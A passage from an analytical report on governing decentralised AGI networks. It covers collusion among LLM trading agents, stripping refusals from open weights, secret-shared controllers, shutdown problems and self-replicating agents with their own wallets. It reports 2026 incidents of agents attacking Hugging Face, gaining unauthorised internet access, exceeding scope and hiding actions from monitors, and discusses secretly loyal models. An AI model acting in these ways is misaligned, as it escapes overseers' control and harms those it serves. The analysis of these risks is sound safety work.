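As with stakes, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In the worked market, that gain is 112.5 a round. If the chance of a sanction is 0.25, a fine of 35% of the colluding seller's profit has an expected cost of about 89, which is too low to deter collusion. Raising the fine to 75% brings the expected cost to about 190, which is enough.

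#### Does enforcement work better than a written ban?

The team compared the graph with no governance and with a written constitution in each agent's prompt that forbade collusion but carried no penalty. It used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. It graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far the sellers had divided the products between them.

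| Condition | Average grade | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Written constitution | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

The graph lowered the average grade for all six pairs, while the written constitution made little difference overall. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so buying agents from different companies did not protect against collusion. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 governed runs involved at least one penalty. It suspended sellers only 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough.

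When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini agents a written instruction to avoid colluding, prices fell below the competitive level in all four pairings they tried, with five runs each. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, by contrast, the written constitution raised GPT-5 Mini's average grade from 2.93 to 3.60. The tasks may explain the difference, since Keppo's agents set the price of one product and the *Institutional AI* agents chose quantities of two. Either way, a ban that works in one market may fail in another. Keppo and colleagues also note that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

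The governance graph's results are promising, but its grades measure specialisation and market share, which the Oracle also uses to penalise sellers. These measures would not distinguish competition from collusion in the worked market, where each seller has half the sales whether it sells 30 units or 22.5. A check for quantities that stay too similar might flag collusion, but it could also flag honest competitors. Agents that learned to share both products equally while keeping both scarce could therefore get a good grade and still overcharge buyers. The sellers' total profit did fall by 16% under the graph, which suggests a real improvement, although fines may account for some of that fall.

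Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds and that markets with two sellers are a narrow test. They are also assessing their own proposal, although they chose the penalties in earlier trials and fixed them before the runs they report.

#### Does the approach scale?

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a governance graph becomes more attractive as the population grows. Ruling out bad combinations by examining the agents requires checking every pair, or 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and nearly 500,000 for 1,000. The graph needs checking only once. The Controller then tracks one standing per agent, so the work grows in proportion to the number of agents.

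That saving holds for offences an agent commits alone, but the Oracle can detect collusion only by comparing agents. In a market with 1,000 sellers, any two might be coordinating, so monitoring would bring back much of the work of checking pairs. Statistical screening could reduce this work but would miss some groups. Pierucci and colleagues also assume that the penalties exceed what agents gain from breaking the rules, but this gain may be hard to estimate while agents are still becoming more capable.

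### Who enforces the rules?

Enforcement was easy in these experiments because the researchers' software deducted every penalty, and no seller could refuse to pay or leave. On an open network, sanctions work only on agents that need something the enforcer controls, such as the certificates in ETHOS.

Tomašev and colleagues admit that their framework needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure", and that too much centralisation invites capture. Others would have a reason to corrupt whoever controls that infrastructure. Powerful people or a patchwork AGI could take over the agent registry or the circuit breakers, then switch the safeguards off or turn them against others.

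In the worked market, a seller that secretly controlled the Controller could suspend its rival, sell 45 units at 55 and earn 2,025. That is 1,125 more than it earns by competing, and ten times the gain it could make by colluding. Even an honest suspension would give the remaining seller a monopoly for as long as the suspension lasted. A public log would let everyone see an unjustified suspension but would not end it.

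One reply is to divide the enforcer's powers. Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent bodies that can investigate and intervene, and suggest that licensed private auditors and insurers could compete to certify agents. Insurers have a good reason to be strict because they have to pay for accidents, but auditors paid by the firms they inspect may attract more business by being lenient. The public authority that issues the licences would therefore have to watch the auditors too.

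Ruan proposes a stricter separation, modelled on the branches of government. Agents in the legislative branch write the limits of a task into smart contracts, and agents in the executive branch carry it out on attested hardware. Adjudicators check the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and refer disputes to a "Judicial DAO". A selling agent could then neither write the rules for its own market nor judge whether it had broken them. A firm that wanted a rival suspended would have to corrupt the adjudicators as well as the agents that carry out the sanction.

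Separate roles protect the market only if different parties control them. An investor with enough tokens to dominate the Judicial DAO might also own agents in the other branches, and token holdings in existing DAOs are highly concentrated. Copies of one language model in all three branches could share faults or collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier warnings that overseers themselves can collude. The guarantee about execution would also depend on the companies that make the attested chips.

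These parts of Ruan's design have not been tested in practice. The proposal is a working paper from the NetX Foundation and has not been peer reviewed. The foundation's token would support the network's economy, and the paper illustrates the system with a design for settling cross-border payments. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

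Adjudicators can examine a payment before it goes through, but a circuit breaker may have to stop a crash within seconds, before any hearing could begin. A person or program therefore needs emergency power to act alone. A separate court could limit how long the halt lasts and punish misuse of the emergency power, but only if whoever holds that power obeys the court.

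## Preventing copies and shutting the system down

Someone who copies a system and runs it on private machines escapes the market's fines and suspensions and can give the copy a different purpose. The network therefore has to make copying difficult if its members' values are to bind anyone. It also needs a way to shut down the original, and the same design choices affect how easily the system can be copied and how easily it can be stopped.

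### Why open weights are easy to copy and change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and nobody can recall the downloads. Safety training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses certain requests. Anyone with a copy can train it further to remove those refusals while keeping the model's abilities, which takes far less data and computing than building the model did.

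Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, without much success so far. *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for open-weight models, found that current defences added during safety training were "largely unsuccessful" under systematic stress testing. Earlier studies had used different attacks and measures, which made it hard to tell which defences were promising. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that defences against malicious retraining weaken as the retraining continues, so a defence that passes a short test may still fail if an attacker retrains the model for longer.

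Goertzel calls openly published weights "trivially forkable". He expects a copy cut off from a decentralised network to be weaker than the original, and to fall further behind as more people join the network. But a much weaker copy may still be dangerous. Goertzel imagines terrorists designing a bioweapon with a system that has a tenth of the network's general intelligence.

### Cryptographic laterality

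In 2026, Goertzel published a proposal called "cryptographic laterality", which would protect the controller that chooses Hyperon's next reasoning step. The controller combines lessons from many fields, so Goertzel expects that a thief who copied only the biology nodes, for example, would get a much weaker reasoner. To stop anyone from copying the whole controller, the network would split it into secret shares and spread them over many nodes. The shares reveal nothing until enough of them are brought together.

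When an agent needs its next step, a group of nodes would compute it using secure multiparty computation, a way of calculating with shares of a secret without reassembling it. The agent would receive only that step, such as which node to ask, which source to trust less, or whether to refuse the task. No machine would hold the whole controller in readable form.

Goertzel doesn't claim that this makes theft impossible. He imagines an attacker with a limited budget and limited time, who can collect public code, snapshots of knowledge and captured nodes, and can train imitations on the network's answers. Let E be any system the attacker could assemble from these, W the live network, and Cap a measure of ability at dangerous tasks. If θ is the level at which a detached system could cause a catastrophe, his condition is

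$$\max_E \mathrm{Cap}(E) < \theta < \mathrm{Cap}(W)$$

The network may be far more capable than the danger threshold, but anything an attacker can extract from it must stay below.

Nobody can test every possible E. If a team of experts tries and fails to assemble a dangerous copy, it has shown only that its own methods don't work. An attack that is too expensive this year may also become affordable as chips and algorithms improve.

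The condition can also fail if the work only appears to be spread out. A log might list ten nodes as contributing to a conclusion when one did all the reasoning, so a thief would need only that node. Goertzel therefore wants reasoning that fails when enough of the right nodes are missing. The same nodes would be needed to reach a conclusion and to activate the controller. A task that drew on biology, chemistry and security would require reputable nodes from each field and independent validators, while a harmless question might not require a group.

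He argues that this protection need not make the system much less capable, because there are many good ways to reason and designers can choose one that is hard to steal. That may be true of some tasks but not others. If the best ways of reasoning about pathogens all fit on one machine, designers would have to give up either ability or protection.

### How nodes can share a secret

The standard method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides a secret in the equation of a curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two nodes together should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

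$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

The first node receives the point (1, 10), since 7 + 3 = 10. The second receives (2, 2), since 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. When the nodes pool their points, they can calculate the line's slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, one step back from the first point, so it is 10 − 3 = 7.

Neither node can learn anything about the secret from its own point. The first node's point fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. The dealer was equally likely to choose any of those slopes.

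As *Giskard* (2026) explains, a random polynomial of degree t hides a secret so that t + 1 shares recover it and t shares reveal nothing about it. To let any seven of ten nodes recover a secret, a network would use a polynomial of degree six.

Nodes can also calculate with shares without knowing the secrets. Suppose they hold shares of a second secret, 5, with a slope of 4, so the shares are (1, 9) and (2, 2). Each node adds the heights of its two shares, giving (1, 8) and (2, 4). The line through those points has a height of 1 at x = 0, which is the remainder when 7 + 5 = 12 is divided by 11.

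Multiplication is harder because the product of two polynomials of degree six has degree twelve, so recovering it takes thirteen shares, and there are only ten nodes. The nodes would need either a lower threshold or a procedure with extra preparation and messages.

Some nodes may also cheat. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) notes that most work on running models this way assumes that everyone follows the protocol, which isn't a safe assumption in an open network. The method in *Giskard* can tolerate nodes that send false shares only if they make up less than a third of the group.

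### Why only the controller would be protected

Calculating with shares is far slower than ordinary computing. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first such test of a 7-billion-parameter language model took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that hide a model's inputs, its weights or both by cryptographic or similar means. The largest model run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters. The paper projects that a model with about 70 billion would need minutes to hours per token.

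Goertzel therefore wants to run most reasoning normally and protect only the thin layer that makes the most valuable choices. The figures for language models are a poor guide to the overhead this would add, because Hyperon's controller is a different kind of program and his essay gives no measurements of it.

But if each protected choice took one second, a million-step search that consulted the controller at every step would spend about eleven and a half days on these choices. Consulting it once every thousand steps would reduce that to about 17 minutes, though a thief could copy the software that made the other 999 choices in each thousand. Designers would have to identify and protect the few choices that make a dangerous result possible.

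### The odds of capturing a quorum

A quorum is the minimum number of participants who must act together for an operation to go through. Suppose the network draws ten nodes independently from a large pool and requires seven of them to use the controller. An attacker who owns a fraction p of the pool controls at least seven with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=7}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{10-j}$$

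This is about 1% if the attacker owns 30% of the pool and 17% if the attacker owns half.

A 1% risk is small for one draw but adds up over many. If the network drew 100 separate groups to hold the same secret, an attacker with 30% of the pool would have about a two-in-three chance of capturing at least one. Larger groups are much safer, but their nodes would have to exchange many more messages. With a quorum of 70 out of 100, even an attacker with half the pool would succeed in only about one draw in 25,000.

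These figures hold only if nodes fail or are compromised independently. If six of the ten nodes ran in one company's data centres, an attacker who broke into that company would need only one more node. A flaw in software that all ten nodes ran could expose every share at once.

### Ways round the protection

Someone who can learn to imitate the network from its answers doesn't need the shares. Goertzel regards this as the main remaining attack. He suggests keeping outputs short, limiting and auditing queries, watching for unusual patterns and planting test tasks to catch imitators. He also wants the controller to depend on fresh information, such as nodes' current reputations and recent contradictions in the evidence, so that what an imitator learns keeps going out of date.

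Constant change would help the network stay ahead, but it wouldn't make an old imitation less capable. If last year's controller was good enough to help design a pathogen, an accurate imitation of it still is, even if the network has since improved tenfold. Goertzel's condition depends on whether the copy falls below a danger threshold, so a growing gap between the copy and the original doesn't satisfy it. Constant change would satisfy it only by keeping every imitation too poor to be dangerous.

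Goertzel acknowledges other weaknesses. An authorised group can still ask for something harmful, and cryptography won't stop it. One attacker with seven false identities can supply a whole quorum. A debugging log that records the controller in readable form could defeat the scheme. The protection would be weakest early on, before the network had built up enough private experience to be hard to reproduce, and someone who copied the system then could go on developing the copy in secret.

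### What exists so far

Goertzel has written a first draft of the mathematics and says this work is "just getting started". His colleagues are still debugging and scaling up the tools that spread an AtomSpace over many machines. His essay reports no test in which nodes ran a secret-shared controller or attackers tried to steal one.

Pluralis has tested a related idea for ordinary neural networks. Each participant in its training holds only one stage of a model, but an attacker could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that prevents the attacker from combining stages collected at different times.

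In a simple version, two stages multiply their input by 6 and by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The network doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later it multiplies the first by 4 and divides the second by 4, giving 48 and 0.625. An attacker who copied the first stage before this later change and the second stage after it would have 12 and 0.625, a model that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 30. The real method uses large random matrices in place of 2 and 4, and participants discard them after use.

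In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes barely affected the models' predictions. A change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3%. When the researchers assembled that model from mismatched parts, restoring its performance took at least 60% of the computing used to train it from scratch.

That could discourage a small group that wants a free model. It would do less to stop a state that could afford to train one, since the state might still save up to 40% of the cost. Long and colleagues ran the tests in simulation on single machines and assumed that most participants were honest.

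### A controller that inspectors cannot see

Preventing theft in this way conflicts with one of Goertzel's main arguments for Hyperon, that outsiders can read its reasoning. The controller decides which evidence the system looks at, and no inspector would see the whole controller. If a bank's controller had learned to skip applicants' savings records, an auditor could not read the policy behind that choice or the past cases that shaped the policy.

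An auditor could submit many test applications to the system and see what changed its behaviour. Someone trying to copy the system would do much the same, so query limits that hinder copying would also hinder the audit. The network could give approved auditors a larger allowance, but that would make their accounts valuable to thieves.

A quorum could also run an audit on the shares themselves. For example, it could calculate how often the controller had ignored savings when assessing market traders, and reveal only that number. This would work well for an auditor who already suspected the problem. An auditor looking for faults that nobody had thought of would want to browse the policy and the past cases, which the scheme keeps secret. The quorum could reassemble the controller for her in a secure room, but that would create a complete copy that someone could steal.

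Long and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same problem. They write that it prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together. This might catch harmful outputs, but the weights would still be as hard to examine as those of a proprietary model.

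### Who can stop the network

A controller that needs seven of ten nodes stops if four refuse, because only six remain. In general, if k of n nodes must cooperate, a thief needs k shares, and halting the controller requires the holders of n − k + 1 shares to refuse. A higher threshold therefore makes theft harder and shutdown easier. It also makes accidental stoppages more likely, but if each of the ten nodes is online 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least seven are online 98.7% of the time.

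The table shows how often a party with a given share of the pool could control or block a randomly drawn group.

| Share of the pool | Holds at least 7 of 10 and can use the controller | Holds at least 4 of 10 and can block it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | less than 0.01% | 1% |
| 30% | 1% | 35% |
| 50% | 17% | 83% |

The blocking party could be a saboteur or a government that has persuaded some of the owners to withdraw. Backup groups would make blocking harder for either. If five groups drawn in this way held shares of the same controller, a government with the support of 30% of the pool would have about a 0.5% chance of being able to block all five.

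With one group, four holders could permanently destroy the controller by deleting their shares, provided nobody had kept backups. If they only refused to take part, the shutdown could be reversed if they changed their minds or gave in to pressure. Either way, nodes could continue their ordinary local reasoning. If Goertzel's condition held, the remaining system would be below the danger threshold.

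Whether anyone would stop the controller depends on who holds the shares. A public safety agency with four of the ten shares could halt it alone, but would need three more to use or steal it. The network's members would have to accept a central body with special powers. If ten companies that earned fees from the controller held one share each, halting it would require four of them to agree to give up that income.

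The financial problem is especially clear in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), which proposes that people who supply computing power for training receive part ownership of the model. That ownership would have value only while the model ran on the network, so the people best placed to stop it would have a financial reason to keep it running. No one could halt such a model alone, which Long, who works at Pluralis, calls the "No-Off Problem". He still argues that the network's transparency, shared governance and wider access would make this approach less risky overall than today's centralised development. But the proposal requires that no one can extract the weights, which limits how transparent the model can be.

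Even willing owners may be slow to act in an emergency if they live in different countries and have to agree first. One remedy would be to make shares expire each day unless their holders renewed them. The controller would then stop if too few holders renewed, although an attack that knocked holders offline would stop it too.

### Open copies and agents that pay their own way

An open-weight model is hard to shut down because many people have copies, and each of them can switch off only their own. Each copy still needs someone to pay for its electricity and hardware, but an agent that earns its own money might keep running after everyone who launched it has lost interest.

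*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such independence could develop. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor shuts down the program or cancels its accounts. An agent whose earnings cover its costs no longer needs a sponsor, but still stops if its hosting company turns off the server. If it can rent new servers and copy itself to them, it survives as long as it makes copies faster than others can remove them. A fully independent agent would also change its methods when hosts or governments found ways to block it.

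Small differences in these rates can determine whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose that for every 100 copies, eight new ones appear each day and hosts remove ten. The population shrinks by 2% a day, so 100 copies fall to about 13 after 100 days. If hosts remove only six, the 100 copies grow to about 720 over the same period. Several hosts acting together could therefore remove enough copies to end the population, even if no single host could.

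Owning a wallet gives an agent only a small part of this independence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but its operators may still be able to shut down the model or the servers it relies on.

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent whose weights come from its own private key, and had a test version of the Solana blockchain reject any step that used different weights. The agent ran for 2.36 days, with two restarts from its host machine. Its network had only 416 weights. The operator could still halt or seize the agent because one machine held everything.

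Some developers have gone further by giving agents control of their own keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how an agent can create and seal its keys inside protected hardware, so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them, inspect its state or sign for it. In Spore.fun, a system of this type launched in 2024, agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to raise money and create successors. The owner of such an agent may still be able to have the host turn off the machine, but cannot move the agent's money or see what it plans to do.

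Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and that most agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically selling novelty tokens. They cite tests in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, though stronger agents have appeared since. They also argue that an agent needs only one profitable line of work to survive, and cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

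One proposal is to watch for agents that buy computing power in unusual patterns, and to give authorities the power to freeze or seize an agent's money. People who enabled or profited from the agent would remain liable for harm it causes. Freezing the money would be difficult, because nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet through the blockchain's own rules. A court could order exchanges and cloud companies not to accept the agent's payments, but providers in other countries might accept them anyway.

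It may be easier to stop an agent through the supplier of its model. If the agent rents access to a closed model, the company that provides it can cut the agent off, however much money the agent has and however many copies it has made. If the agent runs open weights on rented machines, no model supplier can do this. If several organisations also share custody of the agent's keys, no single operator can stop it, so before releasing it, its developers would have to build in a way for the group to pause it.

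## Centralised and decentralised development compared for safety

A closed developer's power to cut off an agent is useful in an emergency, but the company's leaders could abuse both that power and the model itself. Advocates of decentralisation worry most about such abuse, while their opponents worry about networks that nobody can stop.

### The case against a few developers

A closed developer holds most of the evidence about the safety of its systems, and outsiders see only what it chooses to release. It works for its shareholders or, in a government project, for one nation. If the army, the civil service and the banks depend on its model, one fault or theft affects them all.

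The most serious objection to centralised development is that a few people could use AGI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that check. A head of state could staff an army with machines that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to him or her. If those systems designed their successors, they could pass on that loyalty, eventually to the AI in military equipment. Executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security, and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

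Better alignment doesn't remove the danger of a coup, because a system perfectly aligned with one person would help that person stage one. A short lead over rivals might be enough to make a coup possible. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, the first four months will bring as much progress as three years brought before automation. In that case, a company four months ahead would have a system as far beyond its rivals' as ChatGPT was beyond GPT-2.

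That figure is a judgement, and the argument concerns systems much more capable than those of 2025. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. The idea of secret loyalties has some experimental support, because researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

A decentralised network would have no single leader to give the order. But if every node ran the same compromised model, every node would have the secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that don't require a ledger or tokens. They want auditors to examine models, training data and code, and they want security that holds even against senior executives. They also want several independent institutions to have access to the best systems, and armies to buy from more than one provider.

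### What central control makes easier

A regulator can inspect five companies more easily than 50,000 nodes. A company can also keep its weights on guarded machines, release a model to a few testers first, and withdraw it if problems appear. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single winner, acknowledges that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

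*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case, in which all Western development happens in one project. That project would have no Western rival to race against and could use the government's best security. But China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and companies would no longer compete to look safer than one another. Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be better, but tentatively guesses that it would be worse because of the concentration of power.

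Both options in that comparison are closed, so the conclusion supports having several developers rather than a network with no owner. Several developers also give thieves more targets. If three companies hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project would be safer on this measure even if its importance attracted better thieves and raised its risk to 20%.

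### What companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether companies that can pause development will do so. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one overtake it. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause.

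OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it restarted on 1 October with internet access barred and announced the restart on 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

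OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A developer that had already published the weights could not have withdrawn them. But cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for example if a misaligned model tries to corrupt its successor.

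So a centralised developer can stop quickly, at least for a while. But OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, and its rivals were not obliged to stop too. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

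#### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. It is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *Robust Internal Control*, 2026).

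Both companies have since given outside evaluators access, on different terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

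OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company offering access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the evaluators' team members and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security and intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman,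 had promised in September.

Secrecy is partly a matter of company policy, because companies can let outside evaluators in. In a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this by late October.

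Access has limits, however. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on its speed, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

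California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. California has a company to sue, whereas the defendants in the OceanDAO case dispute whether the court has authority over the decentralised organisation.

### One actor in a hundred, or one controller

Suppose 100 independent actors can each cause some harm, and each does so with probability 0.01. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

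$$P = 1-(1-p)^N = 1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can take a harmful step even when everyone in it means well. In their model, each actor estimates the value of a step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and takes it if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The most optimistic estimate therefore decides whether the step is taken, and that estimate is probably too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

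Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such actors share their evidence, demand a higher estimate before acting alone, or accept a group decision. If the five took a majority vote, the chance of going ahead would fall to about 3%. But these remedies depend on goodwill, and a terrorist with a copy of an AGI would not respect the vote.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If shutting down a network required all 100 owners to agree, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, a justified shutdown would fail 63% of the time.

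The figure of 63% depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Chance of harm |
|---|---:|
| 100 independent actors, any one of whom is enough | 63% |
| 100 copies of one system that always err together | 1% |
| At least two actors must take part | 26% |
| At least five must take part | 0.3% |
| Defenders stop nine attempts in ten | 10% |
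| Five actors instead of 100 | 5% |

A single controller with the same 1% chance of causing the harm would be much safer than 100 independent actors. But Davidson and colleagues give reasons to expect a higher risk from someone who has no rivals and needs no human supporters. If that person had a 5% chance of abusing the power each year, the risk over ten years would be 40%, which is higher than the risk from 100 actors when at least two must act to cause the harm.

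Severity also matters. A dictator with AGI might stay in power indefinitely, while society can recover from many harms that a lone actor causes. But an engineered pandemic might be just as irreversible. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether one actor with one copy of an AGI can cause a catastrophe, and on how much worse a sole controller is likely to be than an ordinary participant.

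Acting alone can also do good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much recognised progress came from mavericks, and that their principle might have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers. They counter that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on their admission.

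In AI, the effect of one person acting alone depends largely on what they do. An employee who reveals that a company hid a dangerous test result makes a coup harder, and Davidson and colleagues count whistleblowers among the checks that an AI workforce would remove. But if an employee publishes the company's model weights, everyone can get a copy that nobody can recall.

### Goertzel's seven conditions

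Goertzel argues that whether open or closed development is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges". If the first AGI needs a giant data centre, governments can choose whether to restrict it. If it can run anywhere, they can't, and the risk then depends on whether someone can take a copy and use it alone. If nobody can, the main danger is bad governance of the shared system. If someone can, safety depends on whether the network stays ahead of the copies and can defend against them.

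| Condition | His answer for Hyperon on ASI:Chain | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint: does AGI need a giant data centre? | No, ordinary scattered machines will do | Assumed; the largest open training runs used ordinary transformers and were far behind the frontier |
| Observability: can people see what it is doing? | Yes, they can read its reasoning | Evidenced in small examples only |
| Takeoff: will it improve gradually or suddenly? | Unknown, but people could follow each gain | Assumed |
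| Forkability: can someone run a useful copy alone? | A copy loses the network's advantages | Assumed; he calls it weak against a state |
| Lead-scaling: does a larger network stay ahead? | Yes, more participants make it improve faster | Assumed; the same weakness applies |
| Offence and defence: which gains more from AI? | Many independent defenders can respond quickly | Assumed; he calls it weak in engineered biology |
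| Stewardship: do those in charge have good aims and enough skill? | A collective with constitutional limits | Existing token votes count against it; he calls it unsolved |

His argument about the chokepoint is partly circular because it assumes that Hyperon works. He writes, "In the world this architecture brings about, the chokepoint is gone," and concludes that nobody could enforce a pause. If the first AGI needs a giant data centre, governments can still choose, and his claim that decentralisation is unavoidable fails.

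Goertzel says nobody knows how fast AI will improve itself. METR's report on Anthropic found that development had accelerated, but without a sudden leap. According to McCandlish, the report concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if a leap did come, the first project to build AGI could organically become a de facto world government.

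Goertzel thinks readable improvements would be safer at any speed, but people need time to read them. If Hyperon made 1,000 changes to itself in a day and reviewers could check 50, 95% would be unread when the next day's changes arrived. To keep up, reviewers would have to slow the system down or rely on other AI systems to read the changes.

Goertzel lists five factors that matter for offence and defence: how quickly the harm strikes, whether defenders can see it coming, how far it spreads, whether they can trace it, and whether a remedy exists. Nobody can recall a released virus the way a company can repair a hacked computer. He grants that no design makes people safe from engineered pathogens, and adds that a closed laboratory's secrets may also leak.

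Goertzel's preferred outcome requires that copies of the network be weak, that the network keep its lead, that defenders contain attackers, and that governance resist capture. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold 41% of the time. They are probably not independent, since a network that is hard to copy would also be more likely to stay ahead. Closed development has its own conditions for success, so 41% might still be better than the alternative. But Goertzel gives no probabilities for either side, and most of his seven answers are predictions about a system that doesn't exist yet.

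### Replies from his opponents

#### Pausing

In Goertzel's account, Anthropic fears that a rare misalignment could become a serious one if AI systems build their successors. It wants leading developers in several countries to be able to stop development together and check that the others have stopped. Goertzel objects that arms-control treaties took decades, as Anthropic concedes, and that poorer countries would have to give up economic growth.

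An advocate of pausing can reply that frontier training still happens in giant data centres, and that at the end of 2025 the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computing. A pause may therefore be enforceable now. If a successful Hyperon would make it unenforceable, that is a reason to pause before anyone finishes building it. Goertzel would presumably answer that someone else will build such a system anyway, but nobody has shown that AGI on ordinary machines is close enough to make a pause futile.

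#### Central control

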